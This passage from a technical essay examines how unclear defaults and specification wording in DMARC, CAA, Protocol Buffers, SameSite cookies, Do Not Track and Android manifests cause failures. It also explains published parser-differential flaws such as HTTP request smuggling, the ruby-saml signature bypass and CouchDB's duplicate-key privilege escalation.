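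The value 0 had also acquired an unplanned use. A message forwarded by a mailing list can fail DMARC even though its author is genuine. Some lists and mailbox providers avoid this by rewriting the "From" line, and they began to treat `pct=0` as a signal to do so. By comparing reports from before and after they published `pct=0`, domain owners could estimate how much of their mail might fail under a stricter policy because it passed through services that didn't rewrite the line.

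Herr and Levine wanted to keep this use, but thought a percentage with only two valid values made little sense. They replaced `pct` with `t`, short for "testing", which is either `y` or `n` and defaults to `n`. An owner who sets `t=y` expects receivers to apply the policy one level below the published one.

| Published policy | With `t=n`, or no `t` | With `t=y` |
|---|---|---|
| `none` | `none` | `none` |
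| `quarantine` | `quarantine` | `none` |
| `reject` | `reject` | `quarantine` |

The same step down applies to the separate policies an owner can publish for existing and non-existent subdomains. Receivers' reports to the owner stay the same.

The new tag is also easy to misread. Its definition begins with a request that the receiver "not apply the policy" and use any special handling rules it has, such as rewriting the "From" line. A programmer who stopped reading there might deliver failing messages normally under `p=reject; t=y`. The next two sentences rule that out by stating that the policy drops one level and giving both cases. An example later in the RFC doesn't distinguish the two readings, because it combines `t=y` with `quarantine`, and one level below `quarantine` is `none`.

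### Does t=y equal pct=0?

Vendors disagree about how the old and new tags compare. Postbox Services (2026), which sells a DMARC monitoring product, gives the same outcomes as the table in *DMARCbis Is Now RFC 9989*. But it says `t=y` is "not the old pct=0" and criticises another vendor for treating them as equivalent, which it thinks could loosen a domain's protection by a full level. Herr and Levine, however, describe `y` and `n` as "analogous" to the old 0 and 100.

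The appendix describes `pct` as a way to tighten a policy one level at a time by having receivers apply the stricter level to only some failing messages. If an owner moving up to `reject` sets that share to zero, every failing message should still get `quarantine`, and `t=y` has the same effect. Postbox Services is right about what `t=y` does, but seems wrong to contrast it with `pct=0`. Its warning makes sense for readers who think `pct=0` switched the policy off, which is an easy mistake because 0 means "false" in many other settings.

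The change of tags matters more in practice while old and new receivers coexist. If a domain still publishes `p=reject; pct=0`, older receivers quarantine failing mail, but newer ones ignore `pct` and reject it all. With `p=reject; t=y`, newer receivers quarantine failing mail, while older ones ignore `t` and reject it. Postbox Services considers support for `t` still too limited to rely on. In both cases, the receivers that ignore the tag apply stronger protection than the domain owner intended, which risks losing genuine mail.

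RFC 9989 also covers a domain owner who writes `t=1` or `t=true`. Neither value is valid, and receivers must replace a syntax error with the default if there is one. Here the default is `n`, so the full policy applies. In libcurl before 7.28.1, the same attempt to write "yes" as `1` or `true` turned protection off.

### Why "bit 0" means 128

A domain owner can publish CAA records to name the certificate authorities that may issue certificates for the domain. Each record contains a number for flags, a tag and a value, as in `CAA 0 issue "ca1.example.net"`. The only defined flag is the critical flag, and an authority MUST NOT issue a certificate if it doesn't recognise a tag marked critical. This lets future versions add new restrictions without older software ignoring them.

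The owner has to write 128 to switch the flag on. The flags number is one byte of eight bits. *DNS Certification Authority Authorization (CAA) Resource Record* (RFC 6844; Hallam-Baker and Stradling, 2013) first summarises the flag with the words "If set to '1'". Four pages later, the full definition places it in "bit 0" and explains that this is the leftmost bit. Setting only that bit gives 10000000, or 128. Programmers often number bits from the right, which makes bit 0 worth 1. A reader could therefore get the wrong number from either passage, although the RFC explains the numbering and includes an example with 128.

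Writing 1 sets the rightmost bit, which the RFC reserves for future use and requires authorities to ignore. So the flag stays off, as it would with 0. If an owner publishes a new kind of restriction with the number 1, an authority that follows the RFC but doesn't know the restriction can skip it and issue the certificate.

Specification writers and programmers have both set the limit on this field too low. In *CAA RRTYPE review* (2011), a reviewer noticed that a draft allowed only numbers from 0 to 15 in the written form of the record, which left no way to write 128. The published RFC allows 0 to 255. Michael Johnson reported in *CAA Record type has an incorrect limit on the "flags" field* that OpenStack's Designate, a DNS service for cloud systems, had a limit of 1, so users could enter the incorrect value 1 but not the correct value 128.

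Evidence about domain owners is less precise. *An Empirical Survey on the Early Adoption of DNS Certification Authority Authorization* (2018) found "a few domains" that used 1 where 128 was correct. In a code comment reproduced in The Daily WTF's *a bit of dns*, the programmers of Boulder, the software behind the certificate authority Let's Encrypt, explain that so many users had misread the RFC that Boulder accepts 1 as another way to set the critical flag.

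Boulder's choice fails closed, since it refuses certificates that the RFC's rule would allow. It also breaks the requirement to ignore reserved bits. As a result, Let's Encrypt refuses to issue when a record has an unknown tag and a flags value of 1, while an authority that follows the RFC may go ahead. In *Is LE currently checking for CAA records?*, a forum user complained that people would now point to Boulder as proof that 1 was valid.

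Most of these mistakes probably do no harm. Owners often put the flag on ordinary `issue` records, where it has no effect because every authority that supports CAA recognises the tag. The discussion about Let's Encrypt began with such a record. Its owner had forbidden all authorities from issuing, set the flag to 1, and still got a certificate. One reply attributed this to the incorrect flag value, but another suggested, more plausibly, that Let's Encrypt was reusing an earlier check of the domain.

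Setting the flag unnecessarily has also caused failures. In *Domain with active CAA record in DNS*, Andreas couldn't get a certificate from Let's Encrypt while his records, all with a flag value of 1, also named another authority. Let's Encrypt acknowledged that it was interpreting the flag more strictly than the RFC defines it. In *Renewal failures*, the domain owner had marked the `iodef` tag, which gives an address for reporting problems, as critical. A participant traced the failed renewals to a change in Boulder that made it treat `iodef` as unknown.

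When Hallam-Baker, Stradling and Hoffman-Andrews (2019) replaced the specification with RFC 8659, they dropped the early summary but kept bit 0 and the value 128. Programmers don't always have to write 128 themselves. In one DNS library, published by Materialize, the function that creates an `iodef` record takes a true-or-false value called `issuer_critical` instead.

The wrong number could do more harm if authorities adopt new tags. IETF's *CAA Security Tag* (2025), a draft proposal, describes a `security` tag that lets owners require a cryptographically protected check of who controls the domain. The proposal relies on the critical flag to stop authorities that don't support the new check from issuing a certificate. If an owner wrote 1, the record would look protective, but an authority that followed RFC 8659 and didn't know the tag could still issue a certificate after an ordinary check.

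## What happens when the default is missing, disputed or changed?

The domain owners who wrote 1 instead of 128 had tried to set the flag. Most senders never try, so the default decides how many of them get the protection. The Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA), an industry body, ran websites where people could choose how advertisers used their data. It reported that more than 16 million people had visited since 2010 and more than 1 million had made a choice. Some of the rest may have been happy with how their data was used, but even among people interested enough to visit, only about one in sixteen made a choice.

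A receiver can apply a default properly only if it can tell that the sender left the value out. Some data formats lose that information.

### How data formats confuse "absent" with "false"

Protocol Buffers is a Google format for exchanging structured data between programs. Its *Application Note* says that a basic field in the third version, proto3, has implicit presence unless the programmer labels it otherwise. With implicit presence, the sending program leaves out the field if it holds its default value, which is 0 for a number and false for a true-or-false field, and the receiving program fills that value back in. The receiver can't tell whether the sender set the field to false, cleared an earlier value or never set it.

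If `confirm_delete`, from the invented file-storage protocol, were a proto3 field declared without `optional`, a receiver could not tell whether a sender had chosen false or never set the field. To protect senders who never thought about it, the receiver would have to ignore those who deliberately chose false.

Updates can also fail to turn a security check back on. A program often changes stored settings by sending only the new values, which the receiver merges into what it has. Under implicit presence, merging skips default values. If a server has stored `skip_check = true` and an administrator sends false to turn the check back on, the update arrives empty and the check stays off. A flag that is safe when false, such as Go's `InsecureSkipVerify`, protects people who forget to set it, but under implicit presence this kind of update can't restore the safe value. The sender needs an extra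 mechanism, such as a list of the fields to change.

The label `optional` solves this by making the software record whether anyone set the field. Protocol Buffers now recommends it for basic proto3 fields, and the newer "editions" keep that record by default. However, both programs must keep this record. In one of the note's examples, client A uses the label and client B does not. A sends an explicit 0, B reads the message and sends it back, and A finds the field absent. Neither program reports an error because the two definitions are compatible.

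Go's option for omitting empty fields drops a deliberate false in the same way, so a receiver whose default for `share_data` is true keeps sharing data after the user has refused. Go programmers can avoid this with a pointer, which can be empty as well as true or false, as Protocol Buffers' own Go code does for `optional` fields.

### SameSite: one missing attribute, two meanings

A cookie is a small piece of data that a website stores in a browser. The browser sends it back with later requests so the site can recognise a logged-in user. Browsers traditionally attached cookies even when a different site had triggered the request. A hostile page could therefore make a visitor's browser send an instruction to the visitor's bank with a valid cookie attached.

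The SameSite attribute lets a site restrict this. With `Strict`, the browser sends the cookie only with requests from the site itself. With `Lax`, the browser also sends it when the user follows a link to the site. `None` removes the restriction, which suits services that run inside other sites' pages, such as an embedded payment form.

`None` was added late, as sites originally got the same effect by omitting the attribute. Browsers written before then handled the unfamiliar value in different ways. Chromium's *SameSite=None* (2019), from the open-source project behind Google's Chrome, explains that Chrome 51 to 66 rejected the whole cookie, which was correct under the specification at the time. Safari on macOS 10.14 and all browsers on iOS 12 had a bug that made them treat `None` as `Strict`. Both behaviours failed closed, and they did little harm while sites could still omit the attribute.

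In early 2020 Chrome began treating cookies with no `SameSite` attribute as `SameSite=Lax`. According to Chromium's *SameSite Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, a site that needed a cookie inside other sites' pages now had to set both `SameSite=None` and `Secure`, the attribute that limits a cookie to encrypted connections. The table shows how the SameSite rules alone affected such a cookie.

| Browser | Attribute left out | `SameSite=None` |
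|---|---|---|
| Chrome before 51 | Sent | Sent, because Chrome ignored the attribute |
| Chrome 51 to 66 | Sent | Cookie rejected |
| Safari on macOS 10.14, all browsers on iOS 12 | Sent | Treated as `Strict` and withheld |
| Chrome with the new default | Treated as `Lax` and withheld | Sent if `Secure` is also present |

No single way of setting these cookies worked in every browser. Chromium published sample code for recognising the incompatible browsers, and web.dev's *SameSite cookie recipes* suggested setting each cookie twice, once in each style. Slaney (2019), a developer with users on both kinds of browser, complained in *Cookies with SameSite=None or SameSite=invalid treated as Strict* about "the position that Chrome devs have put us all in" and saw no reasonable alternative to checking browser versions.

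Web frameworks could also omit the SameSite value. In *Same-site cookie attribute*, a thread on a software vendor's forum, the vendor explained that its product set the value to `None`, but that some versions of Microsoft's ASP.NET Core might not send it. This made no difference while browsers treated a missing value as `None`, but after the default changed to `Lax`, it could break a login that passed through another site.

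Google said the change would improve privacy and security, but it was wary of breaking sites. It started with a fraction of Chrome 80 users, and on 3 April 2020 Chromium announced a temporary rollback because of COVID-19. In May, a user called Digital Analytics (2020) asked for news in *SameSite*, and the reply quoted a plan to resume on 14 July. By Chrome 91, the new default was established enough that Google removed the settings for switching it off, according to Chromium's *SameSite Updates*.

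The cookie specification defines the `SameSite` attribute, but each browser maker decides which default to apply when a cookie doesn't set it. Chrome's FAQ says that the new defaults don't apply to Chrome on iOS, where Apple has long required browsers to use its own WebKit engine. The same unlabelled cookie can therefore get `Lax` treatment in Chrome on a laptop and none in Chrome on an iPhone, so a site that relies on the default to stop forged requests protects only some of its users. *SameSite Wiki*, a guide for developers, warns that not all browsers default to `Lax` and advises sites to set the value explicitly.

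### Do Not Track: who may speak for the user?

Do Not Track (DNT) was a signal that a browser could add to its requests. `DNT: 1` meant the user preferred not to be tracked, `DNT: 0` meant the user allowed it, and no signal meant the user had expressed no preference. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) never finished making DNT a web standard.

*Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (Fielding and Singer, 2012), a draft from March 2012, let websites interpret a missing signal as they thought appropriate, within the law, so an advertising network could track anyone who had not touched the setting. The draft also required the signal to reflect the user's preference, not that of "some institutional or network-imposed mechanism outside the user's control". It let each browser maker decide how users would turn the signal on, and accepted a general choice such as "Privacy settings: high".

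In late May, Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 on Windows 8 would send `DNT: 1` by default. In *Advancing Consumer Trust and Privacy*, its chief privacy officer, Lynch, argued that people should make a conscious choice to share their data, so privacy should be the starting point. Lynch also acknowledged that nobody had agreed how websites should respond to the signal, and that Microsoft's own services did not yet respond to it. By August, Microsoft planned for the Windows set-up screen to tell users prominently that "Express Settings" turned DNT on, and to let them turn it off through a "Customize" option (Lynch, 2012).

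Roy Fielding co-edited the DNT draft and also worked on Apache, the server software behind about 60 per cent of websites. The Register's *Apache man disables Internet Explorer 10 privacy setting* (2012) quotes his argument that DNT protects nobody "unless the recipients believe it was set by a real human being". He added lines to the standard configuration file of Apache 2.4.3 that deleted the signal from every Internet Explorer 10 request. On a server using those lines, a user who had deliberately asked not to be tracked looked the same as one who had expressed no preference.

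Apache's list of changes justified this by saying that the browser "deliberately violates the current specification". The March draft, then the latest published version, doesn't clearly support that. A browser maker could be an "institutional mechanism", but the setting was hardly outside users' control, because they could change it. The next draft, which Fielding and Singer (2012) published on 2 October, made the rule clearer by adding "vendor" to the list of those who may not choose for the user and stating that the default MUST be unset. Fielding may have been relying on wording that the group had discussed but not yet published.

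The draft also posed a problem for his patch, because it barred intermediaries from deleting the signal unless the user had configured them to. Israel (2012) raised this on the working group's mailing list and asked whether all Apache servers should count as non-compliant. The objection is weaker when the server is the request's final destination, because it isn't acting as an intermediary. MediaPost's *Apache No Longer Negates IE10 Do-Not-Track Headers* (2012) reported in October that Apache had reversed the patch. In version 2.4.4, the lines were still in the file but inactive.

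The signal worked only if advertisers and websites honoured it. The German article *Keine personalisierte Werbung* reported Yahoo's announcement that it would not recognise Internet Explorer 10's default signal. The DAA did not require its members to honour signals that browser makers had set.

An anonymous commenter under Lynch's May post made the best case against Fielding's position, arguing that leaving DNT off by default is no more a user's choice than leaving it on, and that only requiring users to choose would reveal their preference. In the draft, "unset" meant no preference, not permission, but that distinction didn't help users if websites tracked them either way.

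Microsoft (2015) dropped the default so that websites could no longer use it as a reason to ignore the signal, but DNT still failed. In the final version, Fielding and Singer (2019) maintained that a preconfigured `DNT: 1` would be meaningless, and the group ended its work because too few browsers and websites had adopted the specification or planned to. The dispute over Internet Explorer probably hurt adoption, but it wasn't the only cause, since websites had no agreed duty before it began and adoption was still poor four years after Microsoft dropped the default.

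Global Privacy Control, a later signal, has more legal backing. IAPP's *Mozilla to embed Global Privacy Control in Firefox settings* (2023) lists six US states whose privacy laws require companies to recognise it. Firefox turned it on automatically in private browsing and let users choose whether to enable it otherwise.

### Android: a default that depended on another field

An Android app consists of components, such as screens and background services. The `exported` setting controls whether other apps can start a component. Before Android 12, its default depended on whether the component had an intent filter, a list of the kinds of request it can handle. According to SonarSource, which makes code-checking tools, `exported` defaulted to true if the component had a filter.

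The rule made some sense, because a component that lists the requests it accepts may well be meant to receive them from other apps. But a developer who added a filter for some other reason could open the component to every app on the phone without setting `exported`. SonarSource warns that a malicious app could then steal data or reach other components that the developer had kept private.

Google controlled the operating system, so it could settle the matter alone. It required developers to write a value for every component with an intent filter if their app targets Android 12 or later, rather than changing the default to false. Apps that target older versions keep the old default. *Android 12* (devGeek, 2022), from a Korean developer's blog, quotes Google's advice to choose true for components that open from the app launcher and false in most other cases.

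Android refuses to install an app that breaks the rule. A user posted the resulting error for Open Document Reader in *Problem building app for android 12*. In *Upgrading our project to Android SDK 31*, a developer reported losing more than a day because the error message didn't name the component at fault. A clearer message would have saved most of that time.

The requirement makes developers write a value, but someone in a hurry can write true, which clears the error and restores the old exposure. *Android 12 changes*, a notice to extension developers for the App Inventor app-building tool, at least asked them to consider whether exporting each component made sense.

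### What each repair costs

A new default helps people who do nothing. When Chrome made `Lax` the default for SameSite, it protected users of neglected websites whose owners had never heard of the setting. But Google's rule for Android applied only once a developer updated an app to target the new version, so neglected apps stayed as exposed as before.

The new default caused more trouble for sites that had depended on the old one. Their code hadn't changed, so the first sign of a problem could be a customer who couldn't log in. On Android, developers usually saw the error before release, when they built or installed the new version.

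An explicit value also makes the sender's intent clear when receivers have different defaults. `SameSite=Lax` means the same thing in a browser that defaults to `Lax` as in one that defaults to `None`. This works only if every receiver supports the value, which is why `SameSite=None` failed in older browsers.

Requiring an explicit value also works only if someone can reject whatever omits it. Android could refuse to install an app, but a browser that rejected every cookie without a `SameSite` value would have broken many sites that worked under `Lax`. Chrome instead required an explicit value only from sites that wanted weaker protection. On Android, Google similarly required a value only for components with an intent filter.

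For Do Not Track, requiring an explicit value would have meant asking every user. The October 2012 draft allowed a browser to ask at first use, and Windows 8 already made people choose between two kinds of set-up. One more question would have taken a few seconds and met Fielding's objection that no real person had made the choice. Advertisers would still have been free to ignore the answer.

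## How does unclear wording let one program be fooled about what another will do?

When browsers disagreed about an unlabelled cookie, each browser affected only its own users. A disagreement is more dangerous when two programs handle the same message in turn and the second relies on the first to have checked it. An attacker can then look for a message that the first program interprets as harmless and the second interprets differently. Programmers call this difference a parser differential. A parser is the part of a program that turns incoming text into values the program can use. GCVE's *CWE-436*, a page in a public database of software flaws, lists such cases under the name "Interpretation Conflict".

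### How a check can approve the wrong thing

Suppose a company that uses the invented file-storage protocol puts a checking program in front of its file store. The checker should let a deletion through only if the store will ask the user first.

1. A request arrives in which `confirm_delete` holds the piece of text `"false"` instead of the value false.
2. The checker counts any text that isn't empty as true. On that reading the store will ask the user, so the checker approves the request.
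3. The checker passes the original request on unchanged.
4. The store converts the word into the value false and deletes the folder without asking.

The trouble comes from combining two readings, because the checker tests one and the store acts on the other.

The checker reads a message x as A(x), and the store reads it as B(x). The checker tests A(x), but the user gets B(x). If the company's rule permits both, the difference does no harm. If the rule forbids A(x) but permits B(x), the checker blocks a safe request, which is only a nuisance. An attacker needs an x for which the rule permits A(x) but forbids B(x).

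The company could fix this without changing the specification. The store could reject text where it expects true or false, or the checker could write a new request from its own reading and send that instead of the original. Which program was wrong, if either, depends on the specification. Both may conform if it doesn't say how to handle this message or allows more than one way, but if it is clear, at least one of them has violated it. Published cases include both situations.

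| Case | What the text required | What the programs did | What the difference allowed | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTTP, conflicting lengths | One kind of length header overrides the other; no direct rule for two copies of the same header | Used different lengths for one request | A hidden request that skips the check | New rules on rejecting, forwarding and closing the connection |
| HTTP, ASP.NET Core (2025) | A two-character line ending | One accepted a single character, the other skipped past it | A hidden request that skips the check | The server rejects the single character |
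| SAML, ruby-saml (2025) | A signature that covers a hash of the user's details | Two parsers picked out different signatures | Logging in as somebody else | A corrected library, still with both parsers |
| JSON, CouchDB (2017) | Names SHOULD be unique | One part used the last duplicate, another the first | A new user could become an administrator | Both parts use the last duplicate |
| Tar, a Rust library (2026) | A fixed layout for extension headers | The library skipped malformed ones, which another program might apply | Two views of one archive | The library no longer skips them silently |

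### Two headers for one length

Browsers use the HTTP protocol to fetch web pages. Large websites often place a proxy in front of the server that runs the site. The proxy receives each request first, and may block private pages or check who is asking. It can send many requests to the server over one connection, so the two programs must agree where each request ends. If the server ends a request earlier than the proxy did, it treats the remaining bytes as a new request, which the proxy never checked. Linhart, Klein and two colleagues described this attack, called request smuggling, in 2005.

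An HTTP request can state the length of its body in two ways. The `Content-Length` header gives the number of bytes. The `Transfer-Encoding` header can mark the body as "chunked", meaning it comes in pieces, each with its own size, and ends with a piece of size zero. Chunking helps a sender that doesn't know the total length in advance. HTTP 1.1 introduced it, so a program that supports only HTTP 1.0 will probably use `Content-Length`.

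A message with both `Transfer-Encoding` and `Content-Length` headers can therefore have two different lengths. *HTTP/1.1* (RFC 9112; Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022), the current specification, explains why HTTP didn't make the headers incompatible. Some early programs sent a chunked body with an estimated `Content-Length`, which the receiver could use for a progress bar.

Fielding and others' *HTTP/1.1* (RFC 2616, 1999) specified that senders MUST NOT include both `Content-Length` and `Transfer-Encoding` headers, and that a recipient that got both MUST ignore `Content-Length`. Programmers read this rule in two ways. A user of the nginx web server complained that it rejected a test message with both headers and an impossible `Content-Length` of -1. The user took "MUST be ignored" to mean that the server had to carry on without the bad header. Maxim Dounin, who answered for nginx, replied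 that the sender had already broken the rules, and that the instruction to ignore the header was only meant to stop a server from using a misleading length by accident.

Both readings are reasonable, and neither lets a server use the wrong length. The argument came up again in a discussion of *net/http*, the HTTP code in the Go programming language. One participant cited RFC 2616 to show that Go was right to ignore an invalid `Content-Length`, and another cited a 2022 successor to show that gateways must reject it. As with the CD bit in DNS, people disagreed partly because they were reading different documents.

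*Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP/1.1)* (RFC 7230; Fielding and Reschke, 2014) replaced the instruction to ignore `Content-Length` with a statement that `Transfer-Encoding` overrides it. It added that a message with both headers might be a smuggling attempt and "ought to be handled as an error". "Ought to" isn't a requirement keyword, so a server could accept the message without violating the specification.

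In July, Nottingham (2021) told the HTTP working group that security researchers seemed to have found a way to smuggle requests "even if the specification's requirements are followed closely". He asked whether the group could change "ought" to a SHOULD or a MUST, since the researchers had found a number of servers that didn't reject these messages. His report is the best evidence that the HTTP text was at fault, and not only careless programming.

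The 2022 revision kept "ought to" but limited the damage in other ways. A server MAY reject a request that has both `Content-Length` and `Transfer-Encoding`, or process it using `Transfer-Encoding` alone. In either case it MUST close the connection after responding, so it can't read leftover bytes as another request. As in the fresh-request remedy from the file store, a proxy that forwards the message MUST first remove `Content-Length`, so the next program receives only one length.

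The choice between rejecting and processing is clearly deliberate. *CL-TE-BOTH*, a published test for HTTP servers, accepts either an error or a successful reply. Both permitted behaviours are safe because no conforming server relies on `Content-Length`. The remaining danger comes from older programs and those that ignore the rule.

RFC 2616 had no direct rule for messages with two `Content-Length` headers whose values differed. In an example from the 2005 paper, retold in Lock's *Understanding the worst .NET vulnerability ever*, the proxy used the second value and the server used the first. Klein (2008), who co-wrote the 2005 paper, worked out that the RFC forbade the repetition only by implication, because a sender could repeat a header only if its value was a comma-separated list, and a length is not a list. He suggested that the next version state this explicitly.

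Even Klein's argument relies on a prohibition that applies only to senders, and an attacker won't obey it. RFC 9112 also includes a rule for recipients. If a request has no `Transfer-Encoding` and its `Content-Length` values conflict, the server MUST respond with an error and close the connection. It may accept repeated values only if they are valid and identical.

### A clear rule that two programs broke

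In October 2025 Microsoft fixed a request-smuggling flaw in ASP.NET Core, its software for building websites. Lock explains that the flaw came from how Kestrel, the web server inside ASP.NET Core, looked for the end of a line. Microsoft's *Understanding CVE-2025-55315* (2025) illustrates request smuggling with a message that contains both length headers, which a reader could easily mistake for this flaw.

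In a chunked body, each piece begins with a line that gives its size. The sender can add notes to that line, known as chunk extensions. Hardly any program uses them, and recipients MUST ignore those they don't recognise. But to skip an extension, a program has to know where its line ends. HTTP marks the end with two characters, a carriage return followed by a line feed. An attacker could send only the line feed, with this result:

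1. A tolerant proxy accepted the single line feed as the end of the line and began counting the piece's data there.
2. Kestrel was searching for a carriage return, so it passed over the line feed and treated the next bytes as more of the extension.
3. Kestrel therefore began counting later than the proxy, and the two programs divided the rest of the request differently.
4. Some bytes that the proxy had counted as data became, for Kestrel, the end of one request and the start of another.

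RFC 9112 lets recipients accept a single line feed as the end of a message's opening line and of each header, but not as the end of the size lines in a chunked body. Praetorian's *How I found the worst ASP.NET vulnerability*, the discoverer's account, adds that chunk extension names can't contain control characters such as line feeds, although many programs accept them. A reader has to follow a reference to a second RFC to find the rule about names.

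In September 2023, Amos Jeffries asked the RFC Editor to let parsers accept a single line feed at the end of chunk lines too. He thought treating chunk lines differently was unnecessary and made defences against smuggling harder to get right. Roy Fielding (2023), an editor of the RFC, answered that "The difference was intentional." He said that HTTP 1.0 had no chunked bodies, so parsers for them had no older behaviour to accommodate, and that a single line feed there should make the connection invalid.

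Fielding added that, as far as he could tell, an attacker could gain nothing merely because some programs accepted such a message and others refused it. The RFC Editor's (2023) notice rejecting Jeffries's report omitted this remark. Read narrowly, the remark was correct. Kestrel did something other than accept the line feed as an ending or reject the message. Fielding had mentioned this third behaviour only in passing, as a sign that a program had bigger problems. According to Lock, the attack was first publicly reported in June 2025.

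The RFC clearly defines a valid line, and both the proxy and Kestrel departed from that definition. Jeffries's wording would have allowed what the proxy did, but not what Kestrel did. The RFC is less strict about what to do with an invalid line. Lock writes that a correct program must reject it, and Fielding plainly agreed, but the RFC's rules for chunked bodies contain no such MUST. Its general instruction to answer a malformed message with an error is only a SHOULD. A programmer who knew the grammar could still have thought it acceptable to skip an unexpected character and continue.

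The consequences depend on what the proxy was supposed to check. If it normally verifies users and adds a header with their names, a smuggled request could contain a false name that the server trusts. Microsoft's list of possible effects includes logging in as another user and reaching internal services. An application without a proxy can also be at risk if it reads or forwards the raw request itself. Lock knew of no announced attacks, but thought one might go unnoticed.

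Kestrel now returns an error if a chunk line has any ending other than the full two-character one. Microsoft also included a setting that restores the old behaviour, but Lock couldn't think of a good reason to use it.

In a 2026 case recorded by GCVE, the fault lay in a program called Rack rather than in the specification. Rack connects Ruby programs to web servers and reads a header called `Forwarded`, in which proxies note where a request came from. The specification lets a quoted value contain semicolons, but Rack split the header at every semicolon before it looked for quotation marks, so one quoted value could turn into several instructions. A proxy that had read the header correctly could then pass along a value that changed what Rack took to be the site's host name.

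### Two parsers inside one login check

The two readers can also be parts of the same program. SAML is a standard for single sign-on, in which a user logs in once, for example to an employer's login service, and other websites rely on that service to identify the user. The service sends each website an assertion, a statement that names the user. The assertion usually travels through the user's browser, so the website has to check its signature. Otherwise, users could replace their name with someone else's.

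SAML assertions are written in XML, a text format built from nested elements. To sign an assertion, the login service computes its hash, a short value that changes if anybody alters the text. It then puts the hash in a block named `SignedInfo` and signs that block. The website hashes the assertion again, compares the result with the hash in the block, and verifies the signature on the block. These two checks prove who the user is only if they both use the same block.

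ruby-saml, a library that performs the website's checks, used two XML parsers, REXML and Nokogiri. GitHub's *Sign in as anyone* traces which parser supplied each item.

| Check | Item the library tested | What it compared the item with |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The assertion, from Nokogiri | The expected hash, from REXML |
| Signature | The `SignedInfo` block, from Nokogiri | The signature value, from REXML |

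GitHub Security Lab found that the parsers could build entirely different structures from the same document, so the library could get a different signature element from each. An attacker could therefore use a genuine block to pass the signature check, and an assertion with a forged name and a matching hash to pass the hash check. Both checks passed even though the forged assertion's hash had never been signed.

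The attacker needed only one genuine signature made with the right key to log in as any user. An ordinary employee's login would provide one, and in some cases so would a file that the login service publishes. GitHub was not using the library but was considering it, and had invited outside researchers to test it. GitHub also found that GitLab, another code-hosting site, was vulnerable to the attack.

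The researchers found two disagreements, eight days apart. OSV's *CVE-2025-25291* (2025) attributes one to DOCTYPE declarations, which can appear at the top of an XML document, and rates it 9.3 out of 10. GitLab's *CVE-2025-25292* (2025) attributes the other to namespaces, which distinguish elements that share a name. The second discovery made the planned defences useless, which suggests that finding and fixing disagreements one at a time would have been a poor strategy.

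The corrected library came out in March 2025, four months after the first report. It kept both parsers because removing one would have broken programs that depended on the library. GitHub points out that ruby-saml could have been safe with two parsers if it had taken the expected hash from the block whose signature it was verifying. The parsers would still have disagreed, but both checks would have used the same block.

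The rule that ruby-saml broke was clear, if awkward. In GitHub's own account of normal validation, the hash is inside the signed block, and GitHub identifies no passage in the standards that would let a program take the hash from elsewhere. The standards do invite mistakes, since they put the signature inside the assertion it protects and have it cover the assertion only indirectly. But GitHub goes too far for this case in suggesting that it is "probably best to disregard the specifications" because following them doesn't produce secure programs.

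The reason the parsers disagreed is less clear. GitHub reports that checking for errors recorded by Nokogiri would have stopped at least one of the attacks. That attack therefore probably used a document that broke the rules of XML. Nokogiri listed the errors, but ruby-saml continued without checking the list. The published account is too brief to show whether the other attack also needed a faulty document.

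### Duplicate names in JSON

JSON, a common format for exchanging data, stores values under names, such as a list of permissions under `roles`. Tim Bray (2017), in *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (RFC 8259), states that the names within an object SHOULD be unique. He warns that if a name appears twice, the receiving software behaves unpredictably. Many programs keep only the last value, some report an error, and others return every value.

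The database CouchDB used two parsers that handled duplicate fields differently. People could create their own accounts but were not supposed to give themselves roles. JavaScript code enforced that rule when a new account arrived, and its parser kept only the last of any duplicates. The core of the database, written in Erlang, kept them all and used the first when it later decided what the user was allowed to do. A new user could therefore include `roles` twice, with an administrator's role in the first list and nothing in the second, and pass the check but still gain an administrator's powers. According to the public record of the flaw, CVE-2017-12635, an attacker could combine it with a second flaw to run commands on the database's machine.

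Of the five cases, this is the clearest example of a specification permitting incompatible behaviours. RFC 8259 describes them without choosing between them, so neither of CouchDB's parsers was breaking a rule. Bray had a reasonable excuse for not choosing, because JSON was already widely used and a strict rule would have made many existing parsers non-conforming without changing what they did. CouchDB's developers had less excuse, because they controlled both parsers and could have made them agree whatever the RFC allowed. Since version 2.1.1, the Erlang parser has also kept only the last value.

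A setting can cause the same problem even when no public standard is involved. Fastify, a framework for building web servers, had an option called `ignoreDuplicateSlashes`, which made it treat two slashes in a web address as one. According to GCVE, the option changed how Fastify chose a page but not how an add-on called middie decided which requests needed a login check. With the option on, a request with an extra slash in its address could skip the login check and still reach the protected page. The option's name accurately describes its effect on Fastify, but it gives developers no reason to suspect that a separate security check would still handle addresses the old way.

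### A skipped header in tar archives

A tar archive packs many files into one. Its original headers have limited room, so later versions of the format added extension headers for information that doesn't fit, such as a very long file name. A program that unpacks the archive has to apply each extension to the file that follows.

astral-tokio-tar, a library for the programming language Rust, silently skipped extensions that were malformed. GitLab's *CVE-2026-32766* (2026) explains how this could help an attacker. If another program applied the malformed extension instead of skipping it, the two would draw different conclusions from the same archive. A company might, for instance, scan an archive with a program built on the library and then unpack it with something else. The scanner could approve one set of file names while the other program wrote a different set. Version 0.6.0 of the library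 fixed the problem.

The record describes the extensions as malformed, not ambiguous, so the specification seems to have been clear about what a valid extension looks like. The record cites no rule on what a program must do with an invalid one. If the format has no such rule, that is a gap, and a programmer might well have thought it careful to skip the invalid extension and avoid acting on bad data. That could be true for a program working alone, but when another program handles the same archive, refusing the whole file is safer because the second program then has nothing to misread.

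GCVE gives the flaw a severity of only 1.7 out of 10 because an attacker also needs a second faulty tar program. Microsoft gave the ASP.NET Core flaw 9.9, which Lock describes as the company's highest score ever, although the usual attack there also needs a second program that misreads the line ending. Microsoft was scoring the worst that could happen to an application built on its software. Lock found that the makers of other web servers with essentially the same flaw had rated it moderate or low. The scores depend so much on what the scorer assumes about the other program that they are a poor guide to how differently two programs read the same input.

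## Should software accept unclear input or reject it?

The tar library that silently skipped malformed headers did roughly what internet engineers had recommended for decades. In 1980 Jon Postel, who edited many of the early internet specifications, wrote that a program should be "conservative in its sending behavior, and liberal in its receiving behavior". RFC 1122 repeated the advice in 1989, and engineers now call it the robustness principle. Thomson and Schinazi (2023) point out in *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (RFC 9413) that Postel introduced it by admitting that readers might interpret his specification in different ways. He offered it at least partly as a remedy for unclear text.

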